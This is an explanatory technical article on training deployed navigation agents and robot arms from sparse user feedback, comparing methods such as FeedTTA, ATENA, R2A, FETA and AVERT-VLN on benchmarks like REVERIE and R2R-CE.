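# Training deployed robots and navigation agents from occasional success, failure and goal feedback

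## What one answer per episode tells a robot

Learning from deployment feedback means training a robot further while it is in use, based on what its users say about its work. Most learning robots are trained only offline, which means that engineers gather examples, often in simulation, fit a model to them and freeze the model before anybody uses it. The robot then works in a house, an office or a factory that was not among the examples, and it makes more mistakes there than it did in testing. Its user knows what it should have done, but somebody who sends a robot to find a lamp will not steer it there step by step, since walking over to the lamp would be less trouble. The user may say afterwards whether the robot succeeded and perhaps, after a failure, where it should have gone.

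The loss in new places is easiest to see in vision-and-language navigation, the task of following a written instruction through a building using camera images. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) set out the first benchmark for this task in real buildings. Its agent reached the goal in 38.6% of attempts in buildings it had trained in and 21.8% in new ones. Agents have improved a great deal since, but the gap remains. *Active Test-time Vision-Language Navigation* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports 72% in familiar buildings and 47% in new ones for DUET, a widely used agent that plans over a map of the places it has seen. Success rates fall further on physical robots. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents now succeed in over 85%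 of attempts in unfamiliar simulated buildings. In its tests of existing methods on a physical robot in ten real scenes, one method fell from 61% in simulation to 22%, and another, which separates route planning from motor control, reached 51%, so the user of a newly delivered robot will have many failures to report.

Ko and colleagues give two practical reasons for asking the user only once, at the end: consulting a person mid-route delays the robot, and judging whether it arrived takes far less skill and effort than demonstrating each step. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2025) use the simplest version in *Test-Time Adaptation for Online Vision-Language Navigation with Feedback-based Reinforcement Learning*, where the agent receives a single number for success or failure after each attempt. In *User-Feedback-Driven Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025),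 the user answers yes or no (a success confirmation) and can add the correct destination if the attempt failed (a goal correction).

### The terms

An *episode* is one attempt at one task, from the instruction to the moment the agent stops or runs out of time. The *trajectory* is the episode's recorded sequence of observations and actions. The *policy* is the trained model that chooses each action. In symbols it is π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, I), the probability that the agent takes action aₜ at step t, given its observations so far and the instruction I.

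*Imitation learning*, one of the two main ways to train a policy, trains it to reproduce the actions in example trajectories, usually by minimising −Σ log π(aₜ* | o₁…oₜ, I), where aₜ* is the right action at step t. This needs a right action for every step. In a simulator, a program can compute these labels automatically, but no such program is available in people's homes. Anderson and colleagues' program held a complete map of each building, so it could compute the next move on the shortest path to the goal from wherever the agent stood.

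*Reinforcement learning* does not require examples of correct actions. The agent tries actions and receives a number called a reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to more reward more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on the result of the whole episode, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. A *process reward* scores progress towards the result at every step. A user's yes or no about whether the episode succeeded is an outcome reward, so the algorithm must still work out which actions caused the outcome, a problem called *credit assignment*. The same problem arises when a robot arm packs boxes, where each attempt involves many actions.

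### An example house

Suppose a house has a hall, a corridor, a kitchen, a living room and a study. The hall opens only onto the corridor. The corridor also leads to the kitchen and the living room, which both have a door to the study. The sofa is in the living room. A user standing in the hall tells the agent to "go past the sofa to the lamp in the study". The agent walks from the hall to the corridor, then into the kitchen, and stops.

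The agent made three decisions. Entering the corridor was right. Turning into the kitchen was wrong because the sofa is in the other room, and stopping was also wrong because the study is next door. The user says "failed". There are eight possible combinations of right and wrong decisions, and this answer rules out only the one in which all three were right. If an algorithm responds by making all three actions less probable, the agent will also become less likely to enter the corridor, which is the only way out of the hall.

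The turn into the kitchen raises another problem. The study is two moves from the corridor through either room, so the turn brought the agent nearer to the lamp but took it off the route the user had described. If the agent had continued into the study, a user who looked only at where it ended up would have said "succeeded", and the wrong turn would have earned the same reward as every other move. *Asking Less, Adapting Better* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about episode-level feedback in general, noting that failed trajectories may contain correct decisions and successful ones may contain poor ones.

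Suppose instead that the user says "you should have gone to the study". The kitchen was then clearly the wrong place to stop. But two three-move routes lead from the hall to the study, and only the words about the sofa give a reason to prefer one of them.

### The benchmarks and their simulated users

Anderson and colleagues' benchmark, Room-to-Room (R2R), represents full-size buildings in the same way as this house. It uses panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings, with neighbouring camera positions linked into a graph, and the agent jumps from one position to the next. An average building has 117 positions with about four neighbours each. The routes are four to six links long, about 10 metres, and crowd workers wrote three instructions for each. An episode counts as a success if the agent stops within 3 metres of the goal. The route does not count, because many of the instructions do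 not specify one, so an agent that reached the lamp through the kitchen would have succeeded.

Three other benchmarks vary the task:

- **REVERIE**, by Qi, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *REVERIE*, replaces directions with the sort of order people might give at home, such as "Fold the towel in the bathroom with the fishing theme". The agent has to find the towel and mark it in the image; it does not have to fold it. There are 21,702 instructions, concerning 4,140 objects.
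- **R2R-CE**, by Krantz, Wijmans and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Nav-Graph*, takes away the graph. The agent moves forward 25 centimetres, turns left or right by 15 degrees, or stops, and an average route takes about 56 such actions.
- **GSA-R2R**, by Hong, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *General Scene Adaptation for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, comes closest to deployment, because the agent stays in one building and may adapt to it. It has 150 buildings, half of them non-residential (cinemas and shops, for instance), with 600 routes in each.

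Language models wrote or reworded the GSA-R2R instructions in several speaking styles, some of them imitating television characters. GSA-R2R is harder for agents than R2R. With plainly worded instructions, DUET succeeds in 58% of episodes in the residential buildings and 48% in the others, compared with 69% on R2R's own test. Some of the failures may be due to inaccurate instructions. Hong and colleagues had 15 people check a sample, and only about 80% of the instructions described their route accurately.

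The usual measures are the *success rate*, the share of episodes that reach the goal, and *SPL*, success weighted by path length, which comes from *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018). For N episodes,

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest path and pᵢ the length of the path the agent took. If all links in the example house are equally long, an agent that tries the kitchen, comes back to the corridor and then goes through the living room to the study walks five links where three would do, and scores 0.6 for that episode. Many studies add the *oracle success rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent came within range of the goal at any moment, whether or not it stopped there, and the *navigation error*, its final distance from the goal. A measure called nDTW compares the whole route with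 a reference route. For REVERIE, *remote grounding success* is the share of episodes in which the agent also marks the right object.

Most studies that train agents on user feedback simulate the user. The benchmark already stores the goal of every episode, so a program can give the feedback. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the program compares the agent's final position with the stored target and, if the two differ, provides the target. This simulated user always replies, makes mistakes only if the experimenters add them, and can give an exact position on the graph. Real people don't reliably do all of this, so the reported scores reflect how agents perform with an ideal user.

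### How much an answer can carry

Information theory puts a ceiling on what a user's answer can contribute. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. If the robot succeeds with probability p, a yes or no about the outcome carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

A yes-or-no answer about whether an episode succeeded carries the most information, an average of 1 bit, when the robot succeeds half the time. At 90% success the average falls to about 0.47 bits, because most answers are "yes", which carries only 0.15 bits, and the "no" answers that carry 3.3 bits are rare. As the success rate rises above half, the robot learns less from the average answer.

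| What the user supplies | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, robot succeeds half the time | H(0.5) | 1 |
| Yes or no, robot succeeds 90% of the time | H(0.9) | 0.47 |
| The name of one of 100 places | log₂ 100 | 6.6 |
| The right choice among 4 options at each of 6 steps | 6 × log₂ 4 | 12 |
| The right choice among 4 movements at each of 56 steps | 56 × log₂ 4 | 112 |

The sizes are realistic. An average R2R building has 117 positions, so a named place would give 6.9 bits. The last row matches an average route in R2R-CE.

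The last three rows overstate the information the robot lacks because they treat all the options as equally likely. A trained policy has already ruled out most of the options at most steps, and much of any 56-step route is straight ahead. A "yes" is also somewhat more informative than its fraction of a bit suggests. The robot has a record of where it stopped, so a "yes" settles the destination completely. The figure is low only because the robot is right nine times in ten, so the destination was mostly settled already. A "no" in a building with 100 places leaves 99 possible destinations.

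Even with those allowances, at one bit per episode, it would take at least twelve answers to match one six-step demonstration. Twelve would be enough only if success and failure were equally likely before each episode and each answer gave information about a different part of the same route. Collecting more answers doesn't always close the gap, because outcomes alone can leave the reward for each step undetermined, however many there are.

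### Where the rest can come from

If a user gives about one bit of feedback per episode and the training method produces a target or reward for every step, most of the information in those targets or rewards comes from elsewhere. There are four main possible sources, and each is useful in the example house.

Given the destination and a map of how the places connect, a program can compute a complete route to the study or check which of the agent's moves brought it nearer. But it cannot distinguish the kitchen route from the living-room route, because they are equally long.

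Other episodes can help identify the mistake. If most attempts at the same instruction that went through the living room ended in a "yes", and most that went into the kitchen ended in a "no", then the choice in the corridor probably caused the failure. This comparison requires repeated attempts that differ at that point, and a household robot may pass through the corridor many times before it has them.

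A model pretrained on a large collection of images and text might settle the question from a single attempt by detecting no sofa in the camera images. Its judgement, including any errors, then becomes part of the training signal.

The policy's own confidence is the easiest clue to obtain about where an episode went wrong. Suppose the policy entered the corridor with near certainty, then gave the kitchen a probability of 55% and the living room 45%. The corridor is then a sensible place to look for the mistake. But a policy can be both confident and wrong. In one REVERIE episode that Ko and colleagues reproduce, the agent took a wrong turn with 94.5% confidence and ended more than 10 metres from the faucet it was meant to find.

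## Applying one success or failure answer to every step: FeedTTA, ATENA and R2A

*Test-time adaptation* means updating a trained model while it is in use, on the tasks it encounters. The least demanding form needs no user feedback and makes the model more certain of what it already predicts. It therefore relies entirely on the model's confidence, which misled the agent looking for the faucet. FeedTTA, ATENA and R2A, three navigation systems from 2025 and 2026, add the user's yes-or-no answer about whether the agent succeeded at the end of an episode, and apply it to every action the agent took.

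### Adapting without feedback

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, proposed adapting a model by minimising the entropy of its predictions,

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c),

where p(c) is the probability that the model gives to option c. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when all options look equally likely. Computing it takes no labels, so the method can run on any stream of new inputs. It assumes that a model which becomes more certain will usually also become more accurate.

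In the corridor of the example house, the policy gave the kitchen 55% and the living room 45%. A neural network computes such probabilities from raw scores called logits. One gradient step of size 1 on these two logits to reduce the entropy raises the kitchen from 55% to 57.4%, and a second raises it to 61.0%. The second step has a larger effect because the gradient grows with the more likely room's lead until the policy is fairly sure. The calculation doesn't use the sofa's location, so the same steps would have improved the policy if it had favoured the living room.

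A navigation agent's mistakes affect what it sees next, whereas an image classifier that becomes too sure of one picture still receives the same next picture. Yu and colleagues point out that training on the observations that follow an agent's mistakes can make the errors reinforce themselves. In *Fast-Slow Test-Time Adaptation*, Gao, Yao and Xu (2023) tried to stabilize this training with a method called FSTTA. Updating at every step can change the model drastically, while updating rarely leaves it unable to follow changing conditions, so FSTTA decomposes and accumulates both the gradients and the parameters over time. This makes the updates more consistent, but they still optimize for the policy's own certainty.

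Ko and colleagues report that Tent raises DUET's success rate on REVERIE in unfamiliar buildings from 46.98% to 47.55%, but lowers that of an older agent, HAMT, from 32.95% to 30.56%. On the benchmark's separate test set, HAMT loses almost seven points.

### FeedTTA: the answer as a reward

Yes-or-no feedback on individual predictions can correct this kind of drift in a classifier. *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback* (Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues, 2025) describes training a classifier on a small number of these answers. FeedTTA, by Kim and colleagues, gets only one answer for a whole route and uses it as an outcome reward for reinforcement learning.

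The basic algorithm for learning from such a reward is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. After an episode with reward R, it changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = η (R − b) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, I),

where η is the size of the update and b is a baseline, often the average reward so far. The gradient of log π points in the direction that makes the chosen action more probable. A reward above the baseline makes every action in the episode more probable, and a reward below it makes every action less probable. Without a baseline, a failure scored as 0 would teach the agent nothing.

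Although R − b is the same at every step, the steps do not all change equally. Raising the logit of an action with probability p raises its log-probability at the rate 1 − p. Suppose the agent entered the corridor with probability 0.99, chose the kitchen with 0.55 and stopped with 0.80, and that "failed" counts as −1 with no baseline. The gradients on the three chosen logits are then −0.01, −0.45 and −0.20, so the correct move into the corridor hardly changes and the wrong turn into the kitchen changes most. This is a sort of credit assignment, but it is based on the policy's own confidence. If the policy had turned into the kitchen with probability 0.945, the gradient there would have been only −0.055, and the stop would have changed most.

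The policy gradient separates good actions from bad ones only on average, over many varied episodes, but a deployed agent meets most instructions only once. To protect against an unlucky run of episodes, Kim and colleagues add gradient regularisation, a constraint on the updates that uses the fact that the reward has only two values. It is meant to balance plasticity (how fast the agent learns from new episodes) against stability (how well it keeps what it already knew). They report that after a single pass through the REVERIE episodes, their agent did better than the best agents trained offline.

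### ATENA: more certain after a yes, less certain after a no

ATENA, by Ko and colleagues, keeps the policy's entropy as the training signal. The algorithm lowers the entropy at the steps of an episode if the user reports success and raises it if the user reports failure.

It first alters the distribution whose entropy it measures. At each step it takes the policy's probabilities π and mixes them with a "pseudo-expert" distribution, which gives probability 1 to the action the agent chose and 0 to the rest:

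q = λ · (chosen action) + (1 − λ) · π.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and takes the likelier one. With a mixing weight λ of 0.5, the chosen action's probability becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 and the other's becomes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. These mixed probabilities form the distribution q. The training loss is the entropy of q averaged over the steps of the episode, with a plus sign after success and a minus sign after failure.

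Using the mixture makes the answer change the policy more. In this example, the gradient on the logits is about 1.7 times as strong as with the entropy of π itself. The difference is greatest where the policy is undecided. At 0.5 and 0.5, the ordinary entropy has no gradient, so neither a yes nor a no would change the policy, but the entropy of the mixture, at 0.75 and 0.25, still has a clear gradient. Ko and colleagues tried mixture weights from 0 to 0.9 and got the best results at 0.4.

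A failure still doesn't identify the right alternative. With only two options, making the kitchen less likely makes the living room more likely. If the corridor had a third door, to a bathroom, and the policy gave the kitchen, living room and bathroom probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, raising the entropy would raise the logits of both the living room and the bathroom. The preference between them would again come from the policy, not the user.

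The move into the corridor is also penalized more than under REINFORCE. With the probabilities above and λ at 0.5, the push against the kitchen is only about six times as strong as the push against the corridor, compared with 45 times under REINFORCE.

#### When ATENA asks

ATENA asks the user about an episode only if the average entropy of π over its steps exceeds a threshold δ, which was 0.1 in the experiments. With natural logarithms, that is about the entropy of a two-way choice made with 98% certainty, so the agent asks unless it was very sure at nearly every step. The average can still hide a confident mistake, such as one wrong turn made with 94.5% certainty among a dozen steps with almost no uncertainty.

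When the user isn't asked whether an episode succeeded, a small network attached to the policy, the outcome-prediction head, predicts the outcome from the average of the policy's internal states over the episode. If the predicted chance of success is above 50%, the algorithm treats the episode as a success. The head is untrained when deployment begins, and it learns from both the user's answers and its own predictions. Training it on its own predictions is risky because this mainly makes it more certain, as Tent does for actions.

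The head still helped in Ko and colleagues' tests. On REVERIE in unfamiliar buildings, DUET reached 63.70% with the mixture alone and 68.11% with the head added. Tent, given the same kind of yes-or-no feedback to set the direction of its updates, reached 55.69% with far more frequent requests for feedback.

Ko and colleagues also compared asking the simulated user about every episode with asking about only the most uncertain 60%. The success rate was higher with fewer answers, even though the user was never wrong. This is likely because, after a confident failure, ATENA makes the agent less certain of every step, including the many that were right.

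### R2A: keeping the answers for later

FeedTTA and ATENA use each answer for one update and then discard it. R2A, which Ding, Han and colleagues (2026) describe in *Remember, Replay, Adapt*, stores the episodes the user judged and trains on them again. It keeps successes and failures in separate queues, which hold up to 300 episodes in total. When they are full, R2A removes the oldest episode from the longer queue. Like ATENA, R2A asks the user only after uncertain episodes and predicts the outcomes of the others, but it never stores episodes with predicted outcomes.

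Before each new task, the agent looks up the stored episode whose instruction is most similar to the new one. A frozen text encoder turns each instruction into a vector, and the agent picks the episode whose vector has the largest dot product with that of the new instruction. It then trains on this episode, a random one from memory and the episode that has just ended, all in one update. The retrieved episode may come from another building, since the search uses only the wording of the instruction.

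Training repeatedly on the same episode could push the policy much too far, so R2A measures how far the policy has already moved. It keeps a frozen copy of the original policy, π₀, and computes for an episode e with L steps

d(e) = (1/L) Σₜ log [ π(aₜ) / π₀(aₜ) ].

This is the average log-ratio between the current and the original probability of the recorded actions. Dividing by L stops long episodes from counting for more than short ones. If d is above zero, the policy now favours the recorded actions more than it did before deployment. The loss for an episode with outcome y, +1 for success and −1 for failure, is

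ℓ(e) = −log σ(y · d(e)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function. Minimising it raises d for successes and lowers it for failures. Its gradient contains the factor σ(−y · d), which acts as the weight of the episode and shrinks as the policy absorbs the lesson.

The weight is 1/(1 + r) for a success and r/(1 + r) for a failure, where r is the geometric mean of the factors by which the recorded actions' probabilities have changed.

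| Recorded actions, compared with the original policy | Weight after a success | Weight after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter as probable | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Half as probable | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Equally probable | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Twice as probable | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A failed episode therefore starts with a weight of 0.50, which falls to 0.33 when its actions are half as probable as they were and to 0.20 when they are a quarter as probable. If other updates bring the old behaviour back, the weight rises again. The effect is limited for successes because no probability can exceed 1. If the original policy gave the successful actions an average probability of 0.8, r cannot go above 1.25 and the weight cannot fall below 0.44. In that case, the updates stop mostly because the gradient of log π vanishes as an action becomes certain.

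R2A adds a penalty on the KL divergence between the original and current policies, which measures how far the current policy's action probabilities have moved from the original's. The log-ratio covers only the actions the agent took, whereas the KL penalty covers all the options at each step, so it limits how much the policy changes on other actions while it learns about one.

Ding and colleagues removed these parts one at a time. The full method raised DUET's success rate on REVERIE episodes in unfamiliar buildings from 46.98% to 69.84%. Without the memory, the rate reached 64.49%. Without the anchor to the original policy, it reached 56.74%, and the standard deviation between different orderings of the same episodes rose from 0.7 to 7.3 points, so a robot's performance could depend much more on which errands came first.

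Choosing which episodes to replay adds about three points, since replaying random ones gave 66.54%. Replaying only stored successes gave 66.19%, and replaying only failures gave 53.78%, about eleven points worse than having no memory. That fits the fact that a success gives the agent a complete route that worked, while a failure gives it only a route to avoid.

R2A gets more out of each answer than ATENA and asked about only 31.1% of episodes. But it does not identify the action that caused a failure, as Ding and colleagues acknowledge. In the example house, recalling the failed trip would still count against entering the corridor, unless stored successes for similar instructions offset it.

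### Two sets of scores for the same systems

In Ding and colleagues' comparison, the newer systems score higher, with 66.49% for FeedTTA, 68.11% for ATENA and 69.84% for R2A. They took the FeedTTA and ATENA figures from the original publications. Wang and colleagues, whose own system FETA asks about a single action, reran the official code for both and averaged the results over three random orderings of the episodes. They obtained 53.85% for FeedTTA and 61.95% for ATENA.

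| Success rate, unfamiliar buildings | REVERIE, DUET (Ding and colleagues) | REVERIE, DUET (Wang and colleagues) | R2R-CE, ETPNav (Ding and colleagues) | R2R-CE, ETPNav (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.98 | 46.98 | 57 | 57 |
| FSTTA | 54.15 | 46.86 | 57 | 55 |
| FeedTTA | 66.49 | 53.85 | 58 | 57 |
| ATENA | 68.11 | 61.95 | 58 | 57 |
| R2A | 69.84 | – | 60 | – |

The unadapted scores on REVERIE match to two decimal places, so the differences arise during adaptation. The two reported scores for FeedTTA differ by more than 12 points and those for ATENA by more than 6, so R2A's lead of under 2 points over ATENA is too small to rank the two systems. In both reports, FeedTTA and ATENA improve DUET on REVERIE, and ATENA improves it more.

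FSTTA's whole gain disappears in the rerun. Ko and colleagues had already noted a reported fault in its official code and reimplemented the method. It reached only 46.95% when they gave it the user's answers, and they suggested that the way it manipulates gradients conflicts with the feedback. But Wang and colleagues got 46.86% without any answers, so a simpler explanation is that these versions of FSTTA hardly change DUET.

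In the rerun, FeedTTA raised DUET's success rate by about seven points but lowered its SPL, a success measure that discounts long routes, from 33.73 to 28.66. The same thing happened with two other agents. A yes-or-no reward is the same for a direct route and for a long search that happens to end in the right place, so an agent can earn more reward by wandering. However, Ding and colleagues' table lists FeedTTA's SPL as 45.38, so whether FeedTTA lowers SPL also depends on which run is right.

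#### Small gains elsewhere

The gains are all smaller outside this one REVERIE split. On R2R-CE, R2A gives ETPNav, a planner built for continuous movement, its highest success rate, 60%, which is three points higher than without adaptation. When Wang and colleagues reran FeedTTA and ATENA, neither changed ETPNav's success rate. On the residential part of GSA-R2R, ATENA lowered one agent's success rate from 69% to 67%.

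Ko and colleagues suggest that one answer per episode adds relatively little on R2R and R2R-CE because agents for these benchmarks already learn offline from dense, step-by-step guidance. The kind of instruction may matter as well. A REVERIE instruction names an object in a room, so a confirmed success teaches the agent where something is, which may help with later instructions in the same building. An R2R instruction describes a particular route, and confirming that the agent followed it correctly helps less with the next one.

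Neither explanation accounts for the results on REVERIE's own test set, which has the same kind of instruction in other unfamiliar buildings. DUET starts at 52.51% there, and Ding and colleagues' table gives 53.58% for FeedTTA, 54.28% for ATENA and 58.44% for R2A. A method that adds 21 points in one set of buildings and 2 in another has probably benefited from something particular to the first set. Repeated destinations are an obvious possible cause. When Ding and colleagues barred R2A from recalling episodes with the same goal as the new task, its success rate fell only from 69.84% to 69.26%, but the policy could still have learned those goals from its ordinary updates.

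Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation*, share Wang and colleagues' objection to judging whole trajectories. Their system, CGPI, never consults the user. After each move, it compares what the agent sees with what the frozen policy would have expected from the available moves, using measures of progress, risk and fit with the instruction. It then makes a small correction to the policy's scores and keeps that correction only if it agrees with the evidence from earlier moves.

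On the REVERIE split where feedback helps most, CGPI takes DUET to 58.76%, far below the published scores of the feedback methods but above Wang and colleagues' rerun of FeedTTA. On the test set it reaches 57.31%, more than FeedTTA or ATENA. On R2R it reaches 79% with DUET, against 77% for R2A, and on R2R-CE it reaches 65% with the BEVBert agent, against 63%. All these figures come from the systems' own developers. Taken at face value, they mean that on the R2R benchmarks an accurate answer from the user after uncertain episodes helped no more than a good guess based on the agent's own camera.

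### What happens when adaptation continues

Most of these experiments run through the episodes once, but a household robot would keep adapting for months. Wang and colleagues tested a short version of this by sending the same agent through the REVERIE episodes three times. ATENA improved after the first round, then declined until it performed worse than the model that had never adapted. FETA improved in every round.

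Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is that ATENA applies one answer to every step, while FETA updates only the step the user has judged. The comparison supports that account, but the two systems differ in other ways. FETA changes the policy at far fewer steps, so the policy has less opportunity to drift. ATENA also trains on its own predicted outcomes, and an early bias in those predictions could build up over successive rounds.

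R2A's results suggest that the problem is at least partly a lack of restraint on how far the policy can change. R2A also applies one answer to every step, and it lost 13 points within a single round when its anchor to the original policy was removed. An anchor might therefore have slowed ATENA's decline, but it would also limit how much a robot could learn from a user whose house differs from the training buildings.

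### The same idea on a robot arm

*Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to manipulation. A *vision-language-action model* is a large pretrained model that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. The paper uses OpenVLA, which tends to repeat memorised movements. Told to pick up a bowl, it may miss the bowl and continue towards the plate with an empty gripper, and it makes similar movements even when the experimenters mask the bowl in the image. Entropy minimisation would increase the probability that such a model assigns to the memorised movement.

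Their method, PDF, leaves the large model frozen and trains a small "perturbation head" of 9 million parameters, which adds a correction to the model's logits. At uncertain moments PDF also shows the model several altered versions of the camera image and takes a majority vote over the resulting actions. After the episode, the head learns from the result r with the loss

−(r − b) log π̃(a) + λ_KL · 𝟙[r > b] · KL(π ‖ π̃),

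where π is the original policy and π̃ the corrected one. The first term is REINFORCE, with the same r for every action that the algorithm draws from the episode. The indicator 𝟙[r > b] switches the KL penalty on only after a better-than-average result. After a success the head should stay close to what the model already does, and after a failure it may move away freely. R2A, by contrast, keeps its anchor in place after both outcomes.

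Zang and colleagues tested PDF on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. In their main comparison, the unadapted model's average success rate over four groups of tasks was 69%, and PDF raised it to 77%. In their test of PDF's separate components, the rise was smaller, from 71% to 76%.

That second test also measured the effects of feedback and voting separately. Voting over altered images without feedback lowered the average to about 66%. Feedback without voting raised the average to about 73%, and most of that gain came from the group of tasks in which the arm handles different objects. The other three groups gained one point or none, which is less than the two or three points that chance alone produces with 500 attempts per group. The success or failure answer at the end of a long series of arm movements seems to have helped mainly by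 correcting the votes, and there is little evidence that it taught the arm much by itself.

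## Asking the user about one decision: FETA and AVERT-VLN

FeedTTA, ATENA and R2A apply one answer to every action in an episode, whether the action was right or wrong. To avoid this, FETA (Wang and colleagues, October 2026) waits until the episode is over, picks one of the agent's actions and asks the user whether it helped. It then trains the policy on that action only. AVERT-VLN (September 2026) goes further and has a person supply a better action.

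### How FETA chooses its question

FETA skips episodes in which the agent's confidence changed little. At each step it computes the normalised entropy Ĥₜ = Hₜ / log |Aₜ|, where Hₜ is the policy's entropy and |Aₜ| is the number of available actions. Dividing by log |Aₜ| puts every step on a scale from 0 to 1, however many actions are available. FETA asks a question only if the standard deviation of Ĥₜ over the episode exceeds a threshold.

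ATENA uses the average entropy, which cannot distinguish mild uncertainty at every step from high uncertainty at one step. Six steps with an entropy of 0.2 have the same average as five steps at 0.04 and one at 1, but the standard deviations are 0 and 0.36. One answer is more likely to resolve uncertainty at a single step than uncertainty spread over a whole route. With nearly equal numbers of answers, Wang and colleagues got better results from the standard deviation than from the average.

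Oddly, FETA would not ask about the step with an entropy of 1. It trains by raising or lowering the entropy at the chosen step, and the gradient of the entropy with respect to the logit zⱼ of action j is

∂Hₜ/∂zⱼ = −πⱼ (log πⱼ + Hₜ).

If all N actions have probability 1/N, then log πⱼ is −log N and Hₜ is log N, so every gradient is zero. FETA therefore asks about the step where the entropy is most sensitive to the logits, which is the one with the largest

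Gₜ = (1 / log |Aₜ|) · √( Σⱼ πⱼ² (log πⱼ + Hₜ)² ).

For a choice between two actions, the values are:

| Probability of the chosen action | Normalised entropy | Sensitivity Gₜ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 55% | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 94.5% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.09 |

In the earlier example house, the agent had two options at each decision and gave probabilities of 99% to the corridor, 55% to the kitchen and 80% to stopping. FETA asks the user about the stop rather than the turn into the kitchen. Asking whether stopping helped is the same as asking whether the agent arrived, so the user answers the same question as in FeedTTA, but a "no" counts only against stopping.

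The sensitivity peaks at about 82% confidence. The agent looking for the faucet took its wrong turn with 94.5% confidence, which would score 0.30 as a two-way choice, so a fairly confident mistake can still prompt a question. But Gₜ measures how strongly the training loss can change the policy at a step, not how likely the agent is to have gone wrong there.

With r = 1 for "yes" and r = 0 for "no", the loss at the chosen step is

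L = ± |r − π(aₜ)|^0.6 · Hₜ,

with a plus sign after a yes and a minus sign after a no. The algorithm treats the factor in front of the entropy as a fixed weight. For the stop at 80%, a "no" gets a weight of 0.87 and a "yes" a weight of 0.38, so an answer that contradicts the policy has more than twice the effect of one that confirms it.

### What each part adds

Wang and colleagues replaced the parts of FETA one at a time while keeping the number of answers the same. These are the results for DUET on REVERIE in unfamiliar buildings:

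| Version | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 46.98 | 33.73 |
| Random step, all answers weighted equally | 55.54 | 36.10 |
| Random step | 57.66 | 41.20 |
| Random episodes | 63.19 | 46.86 |
| Most uncertain step | 63.97 | 46.39 |
| All answers weighted equally | 65.46 | 48.42 |
| Full FETA | 68.33 | 50.55 |

The choice of step matters most. Asking about a random step lowers the score by almost 11 points, and asking about the most uncertain one lowers it by more than four. In the same experiments, ATENA reached 61.95% with slightly more answers, each applied to a whole route. An answer about one randomly chosen action therefore helped less than an answer about the outcome, even though it was more precise.

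FETA's lead over ATENA depends on the rerun, since ATENA's published score nearly matches FETA's. FETA's gains are smaller on other benchmarks. On R2R-CE, it raises ETPNav from 57% to 59% and BEVBert from 58% to 61%. On R2R, it adds two points to DUET and nothing to ScaleVLN, a stronger agent that already succeeds in 81% of episodes.

### The number of questions and what the answers contain

On the REVERIE episodes in unfamiliar buildings, FeedTTA asked 3,522 questions, one per episode, and FETA asked 2,475, after about 70% of episodes. FETA will keep asking at about this rate however good the agent becomes, because Wang and colleagues set its threshold at the 30th percentile of the last 150 episodes, and about 70% of episodes will exceed that. In familiar buildings they set it at the 70th percentile, and FETA asked after 519 of 1,424 episodes. R2A asked about less than a third of the episodes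 in unfamiliar buildings.

FETA's questions also take more effort to answer. A user who finds the robot in the wrong room can say that it failed, but would have to look at the robot's recording to judge a turn it made two rooms earlier.

In the experiments, a program answers in place of the user. For a move, it compares the shortest walking distance to the goal before and after, and answers "yes" if the distance fell. For a stop, it checks whether the agent is close enough to the goal. Each answer about a move is therefore based on a complete map and the true destination, which is information that a judgement that the episode failed doesn't contain. FETA's advantage over FeedTTA and ATENA thus comes partly from better feedback, not only from better use of the same feedback. This may explain why FETA does especially well on SPL, with 50.55 against 42.73 for ATENA and 28.66 for FeedTTA in the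 same rerun, since answers based on distance penalize detours even if the agent eventually arrives.

In the example house, the same rule would approve the turn into the kitchen, even though a user who had told the agent to go past the sofa might not approve it.

Wang and colleagues also tried FETA on a physical robot, with 20 episodes in an office and 20 in a laboratory. Success rose from 40% to 55% in the office and from 30% to 40% in the laboratory, an increase from 14 to 19 successes out of 40 across both sites. If the attempts were independent, two equally good systems would differ by five or more successes about 30% of the time. The trial kept the settings from simulation, where every episode passes the filter until 150 have been completed, so 20 episodes per site could not have tested how FETA selects episodes.

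### AVERT-VLN: getting a better action from a person

When a user answers "no" in FETA, the policy has to infer what it should have done. *AVERT-VLN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks for help during the episode and later trains on the correction.

A separate vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, the Monitor, decides when to ask. It receives the instruction, the current camera image and up to eight earlier ones, and it writes a short diagnosis with a verdict of "pass" or "lost". Liu and colleagues first trained it on 40,000 normal routes, then added 20,000 simulated routes on which they made the agent head for a wrong target or keep searching when the right one was in view.

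A state counts as lost only if the agent's behaviour conflicts with the instruction. Distance from a reference route would be a poor test, because another route may be just as good and a wrong target may be close to the right one. In the example house, going to the kitchen would conflict with the instruction, which mentions the sofa.

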